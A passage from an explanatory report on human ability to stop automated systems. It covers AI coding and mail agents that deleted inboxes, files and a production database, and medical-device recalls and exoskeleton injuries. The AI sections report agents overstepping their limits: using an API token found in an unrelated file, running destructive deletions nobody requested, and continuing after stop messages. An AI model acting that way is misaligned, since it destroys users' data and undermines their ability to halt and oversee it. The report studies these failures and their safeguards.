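OpenClaw probably kept running because it treats only certain exact phrases as commands to abort a run, and apparently didn't yet recognise the longer phrases Yue used. Someone replied to her on X that the single word "stop" would have worked, and PC Gamer found it strange that she hadn't tried it. In its release notes for a test version numbered 24 February, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases, and gave "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of punctuation that the software would now accept. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now also includes "stop don't do anything", so all three of her messages would work today. The release notes don't mention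 Yue, but her case probably prompted the changes.

The phrase still has to be the whole message, and "Please stop deleting my email" isn't on the list. The rule is presumably meant to prevent a sentence that happens to contain "stop" from aborting a job, but a panicking person may not type an approved phrase.

Any other message goes the same way as an ordinary request. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes four settings for messages that arrive while the agent is busy:

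- "Followup" holds each message until the current run ends.
- "Collect" also waits, then combines compatible messages into one.
- "Steer" passes the message to the model during the run, before its next decision, but lets commands that are already running finish.
- "Interrupt" aborts the run and starts on the new message.

The default is now "steer". A copy of older documentation from openskynet, an offshoot of OpenClaw, lists "collect" as the default. Yue's setting is unknown.

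Under "collect", the model would have received "Stop don't do anything" only after it had finished with the inbox. "Steer" might not have been much better, because that mode does not interrupt a tool call, as OpenClaw's *Steering queue* confirms. If "keep looping" described a loop inside a single command, her message would have waited until the whole loop finished. If the agent issued a new command for each batch of emails, the model would have received her message after the current batch, and would then have had to obey it.

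Even when an agent recognises a stop phrase, background processes it has started may keep running. According to OpenClaw's help page, users should ask the agent to kill these processes, which may not work if the agent is malfunctioning. Replit, a service for building software with an agent, has a Stop button separate from its message queue. Yue killed the processes without relying on the queue or the model, but she had to be close enough to run to the machine.

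### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In autumn 2026, a developer described another deletion, which took less than two minutes, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. It was supposed to copy the relevant files, then repair and test the copies without changing the originals.

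Ten jobs went smoothly. The eleventh was to clear out an old test copy, called the "mirror", and build a new one. The old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks normal but points to another location on the computer, and these pointed to the developer's live files.

The agent wrote its own deletion script. According to *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report from volny.centrum.cz, the script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, which are another kind of pointer. Windows treats junctions differently, so the safeguard missed them. The script followed the junctions out of the test copy and deleted what it found there.

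The agent removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, or about 540 a second, and 48,218 of them were live. At an even rate, a person who noticed the mistake and cut the power after ten seconds would have lost several thousand files. The warning came from the agent itself, after the damage was done: "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

The developer used Git, which stores earlier versions of files. But his repository was on the same computer, and the script deleted Git's stored contents and history too. The surviving index listed 7,221 file paths, but Git could no longer restore the files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) draws the lesson that a local repository is not an independent backup. Reddit users suggested file recovery software and Windows Shadow Copy, but it is unclear whether either helped.

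If the post is accurate, the agent remembered the instruction to leave the originals alone, tried to follow it, and guarded against roughly the right danger. But it got the scope wrong, because "everything under this folder" included far more than the test copy. Telling it to be careful probably wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

### The PocketOS database

The PocketOS case has better evidence, because the company and its hosting provider both published accounts and agree on which command did the damage. Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

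In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes an AI agent working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. To do this, it used an API token, which works like a password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the production database in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

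Nobody had a chance to stop the deletion, which also erased the volume's backups because Railway stored them in the same volume. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

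More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, though it later did. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company also keeps offsite "disaster backups", whether or not the customer sets up any, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

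Crane claims that customers can't restrict Railway's tokens and that each is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single project, but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest route gave too much access. Either way, a token meant for web domains could delete a business's database. This might never have mattered if only Crane had used the token, since he wanted it for domains, but an agent that searches for any credential that works is much more likely to discover what else a token can do.

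People make this kind of mistake too. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a Railway customer asked for help after using the same API call on 13 April to delete the wrong one of two volumes. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the dashboard. The lack of an undo was therefore a danger to anyone using the API, with or without AI. But that customer had meant to delete a volume, whereas by both accounts nobody had asked the agent at PocketOS to delete anything. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

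### Instructions that were only text

Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote what he calls a confession. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This account may well be correct, but the model wrote it afterward, in reply to an angry customer.

In its confession, the agent does quote a rule from its system instructions against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. The model could evidently still see this rule when it wrote the confession, so it probably could during the task as well. In Yue's case, by contrast, the instruction may have dropped out of the context. The quoted rule is also about git commands, whereas the agent deleted the database with a web request to a hosting company. A person would understand that the rule covers both, but a model may not always apply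 it that way.

Crane mentions another Cursor case, from December 2025. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in Plan Mode, which is meant to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane was collecting examples against Cursor, so his selection isn't neutral. But if the example is accurate, it isn't enough for a stop message to reach the model; the system also has to ensure that the agent stops.

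He concludes that system prompts are advisory, and that the token system and the API should enforce the limits. Yue's request was also only advisory. She thought she had authorized the agent only to make suggestions, but she had connected it to her mail with permission to delete. Her request was the only restraint, and compaction did not change what the agent had permission to do.

### Photos, a home directory and a syllabus

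An AI agent can delete important files while carrying out a request that sounds too harmless to need a warning. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, reports that Nick Davidov, a developer, asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can work directly on a user's files, to organise his wife's desktop. The agent's script ran "rm -rf", a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without moving it to the trash. The agent said the script had treated the folder as a separate, empty one, but it held 15 years of family photos. Davidov couldn't find the photos in the trash or iCloud, but he recovered them after Apple support told him about a feature for restoring an earlier backup. The story is based on his own posts and a screenshot.

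The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost files while trying to build a safeguard against accidental deletion. Agents kept leaving junk in his computer's temporary folder, so he asked Claude to write a script that would clean up after each one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the agent then tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets, including his home directory. The script correctly identified them as dangerous, but the test ended with a clean-up step that reused the same variable name, so it deleted the home directory instead of the test's leftovers. Guillemot noticed and stopped the process, but too late. He later recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other sources.

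Before the test, Anthropic's software had flagged the script as risky and therefore switched the task to an older model. The article suggests the original model might have caught the clash of names. That's possible, but nobody appears to have rerun the task with the original model.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus while using Claude to renumber pages. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, he recovered the files through Dropbox.

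Railway has also had a complaint about an agent built into a product. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, wrote that he asked "the integrated AI agent" to analyse a connection error, and it deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. If this was Railway's own agent, the complaint is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's claim that all its destructive operations wait for the user's review. The customer may have approved the change without understanding it, or the safeguard may have failed or been added later, but his post is too short to tell.

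### Would backups or isolation have been enough?

Many readers blamed the users. The prevailing view on Reddit was that the developer with the junctions had ignored basic practice by not keeping a remote copy. In Krebs on Security (2026), the technology editor James Wilson similarly complained that far too many people install OpenClaw on their personal devices without isolating it, for example with a virtual machine (a simulated computer walled off from the real one) or strict firewall rules.

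How well this criticism holds up depends on the case.

| Case | Separate backup | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions | A recent remote copy would have restored nearly everything | Would have prevented the loss if the live files were out of reach |
| PocketOS | Crane's recent backups were in the deleted volume; Railway recovered the data days later | The staging environment was meant to provide it, but the token reached production |
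| Family photos | An iCloud backup restored them, though Davidov hadn't known about it | Only if the agent had worked on a copy |
| Yue's inbox | Could have restored the mail, but not stopped the agent | Little help, because the task required access to the real inbox |

The critics are clearly right about the junctions. Their argument is weaker for PocketOS, because Crane thought he had backups. He could have known that wiping a volume deletes its backups, since Railway's documentation warned of this, but a customer could understandably assume that "volume backups" survive the loss of the volume.

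Isolation helps least in Yue's case, because a virtual machine protects the other files on a computer but not an email account that the agent can log in to. She was already running the agent on a different machine from the device in her hand, and the distance between them made the agent harder to stop.

Some of these users had relevant expertise or had taken precautions. Yue works on AI alignment (though she called her own error a "rookie mistake"), Guillemot was testing a safeguard, and Crane had given a leading model explicit safety rules. Backups can restore files, but they couldn't undo the disruption to Crane's customers on Saturday morning, and they would help even less if an agent sent a confidential email to the wrong person.

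### How often does this happen?

These stories don't show how often agents fail. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of tasks in which an agent had the power to delete something. Six disasters in a thousand such tasks would be alarming, but six in a hundred million would suggest that agents are more careful than people.

The cases are also unlikely to be representative. An alignment director losing control of her inbox is newsworthy, while a user who loses an unimportant folder may never notice. News sites repeat the same few cases, which makes them look more numerous, and the incident databases count reports rather than tasks, so they can't show how often agents fail. We do know the total for the junction case, where one job in eleven went wrong, but the developer presumably wouldn't have posted if all eleven had succeeded.

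A useful rate would have to specify the model, the permissions and the kind of task, and separate deletions that users could undo from permanent ones. Phones would need separate figures, because the cases here all involve files, mail or databases that an agent reached from a computer or a server. Yue used a phone only to control the agent remotely. These cases show little about an agent that taps through apps on the phone itself.

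A user's own run of successes is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose one job in a hundred ends in a serious deletion and the jobs are independent. The chance of ten jobs in a row without a serious deletion is about 90%, so most users would see ten successes even from an agent too risky to trust with the only copy of a file. Over a hundred jobs, the chance of avoiding one falls to about 37%. The calculation also assumes that the next job is as risky as the earlier ones, which is false if it involves a much larger inbox or a folder full of junctions.

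## What do injury and recall records show about automated devices on the body?

Failures of medical devices are better documented than those of computer agents. When an insulin pump or a powered exoskeleton seriously injures someone, the manufacturer generally has to report it to the FDA. If the company then recalls the product, the notice usually describes the fault and gives the number of known injuries. Hardly any of these devices use generative AI, so their records can't show how often a language model would choose the wrong movement. But a device can get a bad reading, act at the wrong moment or lose power whatever algorithm it runs, and the records show how these failures affect the person attached to it.

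### How a pump doses by itself

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Without it, their glucose rises and they can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid. Too much insulin can lower their glucose enough to cause confusion, seizures and death.

An automated system is designed to keep glucose between these extremes. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts where it is heading, and the pump adjusts the insulin dose to match. The next readings reflect how the body responded. Before a meal, the wearer usually enters the carbohydrates they are about to eat and confirms a bolus, a single larger dose.

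Randomised trials have generally found that automated insulin delivery systems keep glucose in the target range for more of the day than pumps without a dosing algorithm. But insulin keeps working for hours after delivery and can't be removed, so someone who notices an overdose can stop the pump but still has to eat sugar to counter the insulin already in their body.

### Three faults in the insulin loop

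In November 2025, Abbott warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors read too low. The FDA published the company's count of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 14 November. By 7 January 2026, serious injuries had reached 860, with no further deaths, according to FOX 13 News (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that the alert covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, but that all the deaths occurred elsewhere. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* puts the American injuries at about 60, or roughly one for every 50,000 sensors.

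The FDA's alert is about decisions that people make themselves. Somebody who sees a low number may eat or skip insulin when their glucose is already high. A falsely low reading could also lead an automated pump to give too little insulin. If the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too low and the pump's target is 110, the pump would hold the true value near 170 while the display stayed near 110 and looked on target. With a bigger error, it might stop the insulin altogether. It is unclear how many of the injured people had an automated pump. Whether or not they have one, wearers see an ordinary-looking number and would need a fingerstick blood test, or symptoms that don't match the reading, to discover the error.

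The second fault was in a phone app, not in the sensor or the dosing algorithm. Tandem's t:connect app displays data from the company's t:slim X2 insulin pump and gives the wearer limited control over it. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024), the app could crash repeatedly, with the iPhone restarting it each time. Each cycle added Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The recall covered 85,863 copies of the app, and by 15 April 2024 there were 224 reported injuries and no deaths.

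Tandem had released the faulty version on 12 February. In March it told customers to install a corrected one, but in August it warned that pumps with the correction might still be losing charge, and it released another version on 20 August. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall* notes that the pump warns its wearer when the battery is low. Wearers who were awake could therefore tell that something was wrong, but not that their phone was causing it. Tandem advised them to have the pump at or near full charge before going to sleep.

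The third fault was on the screen where people enter a bolus. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, the app ignored a decimal point if it was the first character typed. Entering ".2" produced a request for 2 units of insulin, and ".20" could become 20 units, a hundred times the intended dose. The wrong number appeared on both the calculator and confirmation screens, and the pump would deliver whatever the user confirmed. Insulet recalled 28,919 copies in November 2023, with two reported injuries and no deaths. It issued a corrected version on 7 December and blocked the old one after 20 December.

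| Fault | Where it entered the loop | What the user could see | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libre 3 sensors | Glucose reading | A plausible but false number | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths worldwide |
| Tandem app | Power supply of the pump | A low-battery warning, but not its cause | 224 injuries among 85,863 copies |
| Omnipod 5 app | Dose entry | The wrong dose, on two screens | 2 injuries among 28,919 copies |

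That is about one reported injury per 383 copies of the Tandem app and one per 14,460 of the Omnipod app. Omnipod's confirmation screen probably helped, but the faults also differed in whom they could affect. Omnipod's decimal fault could only affect people who typed a fraction of a unit without a zero in front, whereas Tandem's crashing app could drain a pump's battery no matter what the wearer did.

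The number of copies is also a rough measure of how many people were exposed. In 2025 Insulet recalled the iPhone version of its app because it didn't accept a comma as a decimal separator under some regional phone settings. ItsRecalled's *Insulet Corporation recalls Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System, iOS Application* (2025), a copy of the FDA's record, lists 122,823 downloads but about 80,000 active users. An injury rate per active user would therefore be about 50% higher than the rate per download.

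### Broken bones without a fall

A walking exoskeleton straps to the legs and moves them with motors, usually at the hips and knees. Many wearers have a spinal cord injury, and most models require crutches or a walker for balance. Wearers risk falling, and several have broken bones while still upright.

*Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons* (He, Eguren and colleagues, 2017) reviews problems with five exoskeletons, drawing on published studies and the FDA's database of device reports. In one study of the ReWalk exoskeleton, five of the ten participants had mild skin damage, and two of them had to withdraw because it kept coming back. Another participant had a hairline fracture of the talus, a bone in the ankle, possibly because the exoskeleton's joints didn't line up with the participant's.

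The most serious case involved an exoskeleton called Rex. A user with a spinal cord injury finished a supervised session and noticed swollen ankles and knees that evening. X-rays showed matching fractures in both legs. The manufacturer suggested three contributing causes: the user's osteoporosis, a muscle spasm that kicked the heel stops out of position and misaligned the ankles and knees, and ankle braces that restricted how far the joints could move.

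Misalignment matters because if the motor's fixed axis doesn't line up with the knee's, some of the motor's force pushes or twists the leg instead of bending it. *Assessing effects of exoskeleton misalignment on knee joint load during swing* tested this on an artificial leg and found that the load on the knee generally grew with the misalignment. In a computer simulation, *Study on the Influence of Rotation Axis Misalignment of the Exoskeleton Knee* moved the exoskeleton's knee axis by a large amount, 5 centimetres, and the peak torque during the leg's forward swing rose by 28.8%. For a person weighing 70 kg, that would be an increase from about 21 to 28 newton-metres.

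The controller may not detect any of this. A sensor on the motor measures the angle of the machine's joint, which can be exactly right while the person's joint is under strain. Someone with normal sensation would feel pain and stop, but a person with a complete spinal cord injury may feel nothing. Their bones are also often thin from years without bearing weight. In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, a participant fractured both heel bones after two familiarisation sessions and one training session, despite having been screened by an experienced physiotherapist. The paper lists fragile bone and the impact of the heel strike as possible causes.

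### When the machine misreads a step

An exoskeleton also has to detect when its wearer wants to take a step. According to He and colleagues, a prototype of the Ekso exoskeleton used contact sensors on the crutches to help trigger steps, but the feature malfunctioned so often that later versions left it out. If a sensor registers contact while the wearer is still shifting their weight, the exoskeleton could swing the leg they are standing on.

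*Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, a review, describes what appears to be the same study. One participant fell more than ten times because of malfunctioning crutches, and two others fell a total of three times because of programming errors in the exoskeleton. The falls all happened within six days of training, and each was caught by an overhead tether, which people don't have at home. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* seems to cover this study too, but attributes two participants' falls to starting out on crutches and only one participant's to programming errors. If even reviewers disagree about who fell and why, causes taken from brief incident reports deserve some caution.

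A 2025 recall of only three units has a similar problem. Wandercraft warned that its Atalante X, an exoskeleton that people use without crutches in rehabilitation centres, could lose its sideways balance and let the patient fall. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) gives the cause as "use error". The remedy was more training, and in the meantime certified staff had to keep at least one hand on the device's handles throughout each session. "Use error" may be correct, but it also means that the machine's balance depended on a person holding it.

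### How common are exoskeleton injuries?

The FDA's *TPLC*, a page of running totals for each type of device, lists 17 reports about powered exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025. Fractures are the most common injury. Two reports involve fire, and two involve battery problems. Seven reports list no fault in the device or its use. The page doesn't include the number of users or hours of walking, so 17 reports could mean that the devices are safe, that few people use them, or that few people report problems.

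Trials provide better figures. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, Spungen, Dematt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 161 veterans with spinal cord injuries to use a wheelchair alone or to also have a ReWalk exoskeleton at home for four months. Everyone tried the exoskeleton before assignment. Two people had device-related heel fractures while first standing and stepping in it, neither after a fall. The researchers thought the fractures might already have been there. After they began X-raying feet during screening, no more device-related fractures occurred.

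Nine other fractures had causes unrelated to the exoskeleton, such as wheelchair falls and transfers. People spent far less time in the exoskeleton than out of it, so these counts don't show that it is safer per hour. The group that took it home used it for an average of 86 minutes a week. The trial had excluded many applicants for low bone density or past fractures, so its results don't apply to everyone with a spinal cord injury.

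The benefits were small. Mental health scores improved by a meaningful amount for 15.4% of the exoskeleton group and 16.9% of the wheelchair group, and the results for physical health were just as close. Participants with an exoskeleton reported a greater overall sense of improvement, though they knew which group they were in. Low use may explain the lack of measurable benefit, and the most common reason for not using the device was that no companion was available. The FDA requires a trained companion to be present, which protects people from falls but also leaves the exoskeleton unused for much of the week.

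An exoskeleton can look fairly safe when compared with another walking aid. In *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability*, participants used both the ABLE exoskeleton and conventional leg braces. Researchers recorded 17 adverse events in 100 sessions with the exoskeleton and 31 in 100 sessions with the braces, mostly skin damage and pain. Without that comparison, the exoskeleton's 17 events would have looked worrying.

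### Stimulation that follows the brain

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrodes implanted in the brain. Conventional systems deliver a constant level of stimulation, although symptoms change during the day as medication takes effect and wears off. Adaptive systems adjust the current to the patient's brain activity. They mostly follow beta activity, a rhythm that tends to be stronger when the patient is slow and stiff.

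Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, set up a commercial adaptive stimulation system in eight patients. The clinician chooses two thresholds for beta activity and two limits for the current. The current increases when beta activity rises above the upper threshold and decreases when beta activity falls below the lower one, but it always stays within the limits, which were only about 0.6 milliamps apart on average.

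Patients can't feel their beta activity, so they learn of a wrong setting through their symptoms. With too little stimulation, some had more trouble moving during the day, stayed stiff longer in the morning or had painful cramps at night. With too much, they had more dyskinesia (involuntary movements) or less distinct speech. In 6 of the 16 brain hemispheres, the current was stuck at one of its limits at the first follow-up visit, so the device wasn't adapting even though it was running as programmed.

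The most troubling error can reinforce itself. Movement creates electrical artefacts in the recording, which can register as beta activity. In a patient with dyskinesia, frequent movement raises this false signal, so the device increases the current, which can worsen the dyskinesia. The upper limit on current keeps this from escalating indefinitely. For a patient whose signal rose falsely during walking, the researchers lowered that limit, took the signal from the less affected side of the brain, and set the device to wait 3.6 seconds before responding. A longer wait filters out short artefacts but slows the response to real symptoms.

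Patients needed almost eight programming visits on average, and one gave up because the visits were too much trouble for the possible benefit. The effort seems to have been worthwhile for the others, as average well-being rose from 5.9 to 6.7 points and six of the eight stayed on adaptive stimulation. But patients knew which mode they were in, and two had significantly worse dyskinesia.

*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which motor symptoms improved by about 34% more than with constant stimulation, but each study had fewer than 15 participants. It also describes a larger trial, ADAPT-PD, which enrolled 68 people. According to *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, the trial mainly tested whether patients had a *similar* amount of good time with adaptive and constant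 stimulation. A positive answer would show that adapting the current does little harm, but not that it helps.

### Burns, strain and people who shouldn't use EMS

Muscle stimulators that work through the skin avoid surgery, but they have other hazards, the best known being a burn under an electrode. If a pad peels off until only a quarter of it touches the skin, and the stimulator keeps the current constant, that quarter carries four times as much current per square centimetre. Normally this stings and the wearer pulls the pad off, but a person with numb skin may not notice until the damage is visible.

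Strong or repeated contractions can also leave muscles sore or strained, and doctors have described cases of rhabdomyolysis after intense whole-body EMS workouts. In this condition, damaged muscle releases its contents into the blood, which can injure the kidneys.

Some people shouldn't use EMS at all, or should use it only with medical advice. The clearest case is someone with a pacemaker or an implanted defibrillator, because the current can interfere with the device. Manufacturers also commonly warn against use during pregnancy or with epilepsy, and against placing electrodes over broken skin, on the front of the neck or across the chest. A camera can't reliably detect these risk factors, and the joint rules in Ho and colleagues' stimulation suit can't detect a pacemaker or a dried-out pad, so a person has to check for them before the model sends its first command. It is not known whether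 adding a model makes any of these harms more likely.

### What the reports leave out

In the United States, manufacturers have reporting duties, but patients and clinicians mostly report by choice. A person who wakes with high glucose may blame dinner rather than the device and never report it. Reports can also be incomplete or duplicated. *National Analysis of Adverse Events Involving Distal Radius Plate Systems*, a study of wrist implants that used the same FDA database, had to merge follow-up reports, remove duplicates and exclude entries with missing codes before counting events.

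Published research also has gaps. Only 36 of the 87 exoskeleton studies in the systematic review on gait training gave any information about adverse effects. The other 51 may have had none, or may not have recorded them. Researchers find more adverse effects when they record everything. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability of the ABLE lower-limb* deliberately included skin marks and minor bruises, and counted eight device-related events, most of them mild.

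The FDA is replacing its device database with a combined system called AEMS, which it launched in March 2026. According to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*, the agency planned to include device reports by the end of May. Faster publication should make a pattern like the Tandem injuries easier to spot, but the data will still leave out problems that nobody reports and the number of people using a device.

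Injury and recall records contain mostly the cases where a person failed to catch an error, so they can't be used to measure how often people succeed. This is their most important gap for the question of human control. If somebody types ".2", sees "2 units" on the screen and corrects it, no injury occurs and probably nobody files a report. The two reported Omnipod injuries could be the only times the fault got past a user, or there could have been dozens more with milder effects.

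### The same failures in different devices

False sensor data caused problems in both the glucose sensors and the brain stimulators, but in different ways. A glucose sensor that always reads low pushes the algorithm towards a steady but wrong level. In a brain stimulator, a movement artefact can make the effect of stimulation look like a reason to stimulate more. A muscle stimulator that uses a camera to check its results could have either problem. If the camera doesn't detect that a cap has already turned, the device may keep stimulating the muscles to turn it.

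Bad timing is most dangerous when the body is bearing weight, as with the crutch sensors. It's also hard to eliminate, because a device that waits for a clearer signal responds late. The Tandem pumps stopped when they lost power, and exoskeleton makers have had to plan for power loss too. A study by He and colleagues found that a ReWalk without power sinks slowly into a sitting position, whereas the Indego and Ekso lock their knees.

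Interface errors may carry over to AI systems most directly. The Omnipod user approved the dose, and the pump delivered it. An AI agent that shows a plan and waits for the user to approve it relies on the same kind of check. More accurate dosing predictions would not have fixed a dropped decimal point or a crashing phone app. Similarly, a more capable language model would not detect a loose electrode unless something measured it.

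## Can a person notice a wrong action and stop it in time?

Injury records leave out the errors that people catch. Another way to find out whether people can stop a machine is to compare their speed with its speed. The person has to notice that something is wrong, decide to intervene and send a stop signal, and then the device has to halt. A stop prevents the harm only if all of this is quick enough:

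**detection + decision + sending + halt < time to harm**

The left side is the *stopping time*, which runs from the start of the wrong action until its effect ends. The time to harm runs from the same start to the last moment when stopping would still help, which may be well before anyone can see the damage.

### Files, databases and insulin

When the coding agent followed the Windows junctions, the damage built up steadily. By TechRadar's figures it deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, or about 468 a second. At an even rate, the developer's losses would have depended on his stopping time like this:

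| Stopping time | Live files lost |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 470 |
| 3 seconds | about 1,400 |
| 10 seconds | about 4,700 |
| 1 minute | about 28,000 |

Ten seconds would be quick for someone who has to look up from other work, understand the scrolling text and find the right key. But reacting even a second sooner would have saved some files.

Reacting within nine seconds would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent made a single request that nobody could cancel once it was sent.

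Insulin keeps working for hours after it is delivered, even if the wearer stops the pump right away. Wearers who notice that they have received too much usually have time to eat sugar, but someone who is asleep, or whose sensor shows a false but plausible reading, may not notice for most of the night.

### Two ways to stop an arm

The muscle-stimulation suit that Ho and colleagues built lets its wearer interrupt a movement by saying "EMS stop" or "EMS pause", or by moving the joint against the stimulation, which the motion sensors detect. The software that detects spoken commands runs as a separate process, so presumably it can still respond while the rest of the system waits for the language model.

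Suppose the suit moves someone's hand towards a hot pan 40 centimetres away, at 20 centimetres per second. The time to harm is two seconds. The times below are invented for illustration:

| Step | Saying "EMS stop" | Pulling the arm back |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the movement is wrong | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Decide to stop it | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Send the signal | 1.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Current off, muscle relaxes | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
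| **Stopping time** | **2.1 s** | **1.1 s** |

With these numbers the spoken command comes just too late. The real times will differ, but speaking is likely to be slower, because the person has to finish the words before the software can recognise them.

Pulling back cuts the current only if the joint moves in the opposite direction. A frightened person may stiffen and hold the arm still instead, and then only the three-second check cuts the current. Depending on the settings, the suit may then skip that movement and carry on with the next one. Pulling back also takes strength that some of the people most likely to need physical assistance don't have.

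### A press that people couldn't hold back

In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) timed a very small movement. Twelve participants each rested two fingers on a force sensor. They had to press as fast as possible when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. In one condition, a stimulator contracted their finger muscles on every trial, whichever light was showing.

The current started 179 milliseconds after the light, on average. On green lights the press registered at 232 milliseconds, roughly 53 milliseconds after the current started. In practice trials without stimulation, the same people needed 258 milliseconds to see the light, decide and press. The machine therefore finished the press before they would normally have pressed on their own.

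On red lights, participants were "rarely successful in resisting the stimulation". They responded correctly on 50.4% of all trials. Half the lights were green, so a press on every trial would have scored 50%.

These participants had a warning because the red light came on before the current. Someone whose only warning is the movement has less time to react. The participants took 199 milliseconds to press in a task that required no decision, so a person who started reacting when the current came on would be about 150 milliseconds late. People tend to react slightly faster to touch than to light, but the difference is much smaller than 150 milliseconds.

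The current averaged 10.8 milliamps and was no stronger than the participants had found acceptable, so a comfortable level of stimulation is not necessarily one that the wearer can resist. However, the press only had to reach 60 grams of force, about as much as a keyboard key needs. Swinging an arm across a table takes far longer, and the wearer might well stop it partway. Small movements like pressing Enter or releasing a camera shutter are usually too quick to stop.

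### Twelve people and five kinds of error

Ho and colleagues studied slower movements and deliberately gave people wrong ones. Their 12 right-handed participants, aged about 25 on average, each did six tasks in random order, for a total of 72 trials. They opened a tilt-turn window, pitted an avocado with a special tool, opened a child-proof pill bottle, painted with a spray can, took two pictures with a disposable camera and moved nails with a magnetic sweeper.

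The window task used correct instructions from the start. The other five were *forced-error trials*, in which researchers deliberately make a system act wrongly to see what the person does. Each began with a different one of the five errors described earlier, such as meaningless elbow movements with the camera or shaking the left hand when the spray can was in the right. If the participant said "EMS, think again", the system then produced the correct movements.

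Participants controlled the system by voice, but an experimenter listened and triggered the matching stimulation so that speech recognition errors wouldn't affect the results. The researchers generated every sequence in advance, which removed the usual wait of about 24 seconds. They turned off the spoken preview of each movement to see how people reacted to the stimulation alone.

All 12 participants opened the window. The paper reports an overall success rate of 92%, and 90% for tasks that began with an error. These rates are consistent with 66 of 72 trials and 54 of 60. It also reports that participants recovered by asking for new instructions in 65% of cases and without asking in 28%.

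The last two figures add up to 93%, but it is unclear what they are percentages of. If they are percentages of the 60 forced-error trials, the total exceeds the 90% that succeeded. If they are percentages of the 54 successes, about four successes are missing. Either way, people asked again about twice as often as they managed alone.

Among the people who managed alone, one noticed that the sweeper picked up no nails when the stimulation made her pull the handle, so she added a release movement and worked out the mechanism. Another ignored the odd elbow movements and followed the rest of the camera instructions. Only one person explicitly moved the shaking from the left hand to the right. Those who asked again had either watched the task fail or spotted the mistake as it happened. One, whose shaking left hand was just shifting the paper around, said, "I am pretty sure this isn't right".

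Six of the 60 forced-error trials failed. In one, the participant never got the pill bottle open. The other five were all on the spray-can task, where only seven of the 12 participants succeeded. The five who failed did paint, but they never reported understanding that the can must be shaken first, so the researchers counted their trials as failures.

A likely reason is that an unshaken can still sprays paint, so the participants had nothing to make them suspicious, whereas a pill bottle that stays shut makes it obvious that something is wrong. This was a single task, and the cause could be particular to spray cans or to that kind of error. But the result matches what happened with the glucose sensors, where the dangerous readings looked normal.

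### Recovering from an error is not stopping it

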